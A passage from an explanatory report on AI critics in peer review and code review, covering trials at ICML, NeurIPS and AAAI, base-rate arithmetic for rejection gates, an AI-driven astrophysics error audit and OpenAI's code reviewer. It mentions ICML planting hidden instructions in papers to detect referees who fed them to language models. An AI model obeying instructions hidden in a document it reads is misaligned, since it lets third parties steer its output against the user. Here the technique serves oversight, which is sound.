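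Economics journals avoid part of the trade-off by sending the complaints to a paper's authors, who can check them most easily. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, told members of the American Economic Association that its journals would use Refine on papers when editors have invited a revision or are seriously considering inviting one. Refine checks only for technical mistakes. Authors receive its comments and need to address only those they find useful, so a false complaint takes some time to read but doesn't become a condition of publication. The Econometric Society also uses Refine, according to the company's announcement in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026).

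Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) includes an estimate by Golub, one of the creators of Refine, that the tool found problems in at least a third of papers that had already been through referees at top journals. The estimate comes without a definition of "problem" or a count of false complaints.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when referees use AI themselves. Some papers and referees at ICML 2026 were randomly assigned to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let referees use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, though reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when language models were allowed.

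In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of referees under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Because so many referees broke the rules, the trial measures the effect of announcing a policy and provides little evidence about AI critics.

An experiment at NeurIPS in 2026 should provide more evidence. For each paper, it randomly assigns referees to work alone, chat freely with a language model, or use one with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition the referee was in. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

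### A gate that can reject papers

A gate gives one verdict per paper, so it has a false-alarm rate, unlike an open-ended critique. But even a low rate produces many false alarms when fatal flaws are rare.

Suppose that 1% of papers have a fatal flaw, and that a critic flags 80% of those papers and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 papers, 100 have a fatal flaw, and the critic flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound papers. Only 80 of the 575 flagged papers, or about 14%, have a fatal flaw. In general:

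share of flagged papers with a fatal flaw = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the share of papers that have a fatal flaw (the base rate), *r* is the share of those flawed papers the critic flags, and *f* is the share of sound papers it flags. The table keeps *r* at 80% and *f* at 5%. Its middle rows use the rates of major errors found in the mathematics preprints, though that search probably missed some errors.

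| Base rate | Flawed papers flagged, per 10,000 | Sound papers flagged, per 10,000 | Share of flagged papers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1.46% | 117 | 493 | 19% |
| 5.95% | 476 | 470 | 50% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

The same critic can be right about most of the papers it flags in one setting and wrong about most of them in another. It will also become less reliable as a gate if more authors check their drafts with AI. Fewer papers will then have a fatal flaw, so a larger share of its flags will be wrong. Its recall will also fall, because the remaining flaws will tend to be ones that AI critics miss.

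If 1% of papers are flawed, the critic could flag at most 0.09% of sound papers for 90% of its flagged papers to be flawed. To show with 95% confidence that the critic meets this standard, a tester would need to run it on about 3,300 papers known to be sound without one false alarm. Even the 5% in the example is optimistic for some critics. Each of the six combinations that Jin tested averaged more than one complaint per accepted paper that it wrongly presented as grounds for rejection. A gate that acted on every such complaint would reject a large share of good papers.

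The results are much better if a flag leads to a human check instead of a rejection. An editor who spent seven minutes on each of the 575 flagged papers would finish in about 67 hours, though a fatal flaw may take longer to confirm. The 495 sound papers among them would then get an unnecessary second look. Only 20 of the 9,425 unflagged papers, or 0.2%, would have a fatal flaw. The unflagged papers would still need review, since papers can be bad in many other ways.

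The editor also needs a specific flaw to check, and the critic's overall verdict may not follow from the flaws it lists. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a critique and suggestions before deciding whether to accept a paper. What the models wrote did not consistently support their decisions. Most of the detailed analysis used Qwen2.5-14B, a small and old model, so current models may be more consistent.

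AAAI kept decisions with humans, and the American Economic Association ruled out using Refine to screen submissions in bulk. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, makes the same distinction in response to King and Worthington. He accepts that AI reviews can help improve papers, but argues that deciding what to publish requires an accountable editor.

Base rates also matter when conferences check whether referees broke rules on language models. ICML rejected papers submitted by referees who had broken its rules, so a wrongful accusation could lead to a paper's rejection. If a text detector wrongly flags 1% of honest reviews, 50,000 such reviews would lead to 500 wrongful accusations. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a study of five detectors which concluded that even low false-positive rates would lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference. ICML instead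 planted hidden instructions in papers. These affect a review only if someone gives the paper to a language model, and ICML identified several hundred reviews this way.

### A public search for errors in published papers

In a public search, the person who runs the critic gets the attention, while the accused authors and other experts do much of the checking. Missing an error leaves the literature no worse, but a false accusation can damage someone's reputation, and a later correction may not reach everyone who saw the accusation.

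In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that a project using Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that the project advertised an audit of 50,000 papers but gave most of them only a shallow screening for signs such as plagiarism and chatbot text. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, or about 1.3 per paper.

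Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few of the listed errors in papers Torrey knew. The first on the list concerned a claim that simulations of galaxies match observations. Torrey didn't consider it an error, because he thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The proposed correction relied heavily on one calibration method that researchers in the field generally avoid using alone. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own mistakes, and that the project took up experts' time instead of saving it. Torrey looked at only a few, so the precision of the whole list is unknown. But even at the 83% precision that Bianchi's team measured for their GPT-5 checker, a list of 872 would contain about 147 false positives.

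In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports a better experience on a smaller scale. He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas he works in. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in a proof from his own 2023 paper, in a section he had long doubted. Five correct flags are too few to establish high precision, since a critic that is right only half the time would get five out of five right about once in 32 attempts.

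Castillo-Ramirez's critic flagged far fewer papers than were flagged in the other search, and the mistakes it reported were mathematical, so an expert could settle each one by working through the proof. He also checked the complaints before publishing anything. Someone planning a larger search could likewise have a specialist confirm each complaint and give the authors a chance to respond before publication. They could publish only as many complaints as the specialists have time to check.

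### Review of AI-written code and answers

Developers often read an automatic reviewer's comments while trying to finish something else. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its code reviewer because people bypass slow or noisy tools, which then catch nothing. In October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. At that volume, one false comment for every ten changes would mean more than 10,000 false comments a day.

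Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes a noisy AI code reviewer. Its engineers first gave a language model the changed lines of code and a rough prompt. The model returned vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

OpenAI's users can change the balance between precision and recall by asking for anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. A team might reasonably choose high recall for code that handles payments and high precision for a throwaway script.

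AI-written code makes the choice harder. The developer who requested it may not know it well, so checking a complaint takes longer and a missed problem is less likely to be noticed later. The reviewer may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and at OpenAI both use the same underlying model. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely by itself. Authors altered the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. The comments may have been less accurate, or people may have been less willing to act on them.

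A precise reviewer also returns more reviews without comments, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat such reviews as a guarantee of safety. The reviewer could reduce this risk by listing what it checked and what it could not, which would add little for the developer to read.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it uses automatic checks to train models that write code. It tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts some false alarms, because no person has to read them. However, a model trained to satisfy an oversensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious or stilted code.

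The same distinction applies to AI-written answers. If a program uses the complaints to revise an answer before anyone sees it, a false complaint wastes some computing time and perhaps causes an unnecessary change. Precision matters more when a person has to read the complaints alongside the answer.

### Can readers just ignore the bad complaints?

The usual argument for high recall is that a reader can discard a bad complaint but can't see a missing one. OpenAI's experiment with CriticGPT supports this, because contractors who edited the AI's critiques removed invented bugs while losing few real ones. Some AAAI committee members also credited the AI review with finding something difficult, but this is weaker evidence because nobody checked whether those findings were right.

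The counterargument is that readers have limited attention and stop trusting a critic that wastes it. In the ICLR trial, referees who revised their reviews adopted a larger share of the suggestions when they had received fewer. But Thakkar and colleagues did not assign the number of suggestions at random, so the longest lists may have gone to the most careless referees. In the AAAI survey, nitpicking and excessive length were among the five most common criticisms of the AI reviews. OpenAI bases its claim that people bypass noisy tools on its experience as a developer. None of this evidence comes from following readers over time to see whether false complaints made them ignore valid ones.

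Limited attention can make a longer list worse even if trust never falls. In the invented example of a paper with ten flaws, the critic's list of 8 complaints included four important flaws, and its list of 20 included seven. A reader who has time to check only 8 complaints finds all four from the short list, but an average of 2.8 from the long list if it is in random order. The long list is better only for a reader who checks at least 12 complaints.

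If the critic puts its best complaints first, the conflict mostly disappears. A reader who stops after eight complaints finds four important flaws in either list, and one who reads the whole long list finds seven. But this requires a critic that can rank its complaints by importance, and Jin's results suggest that many can't.
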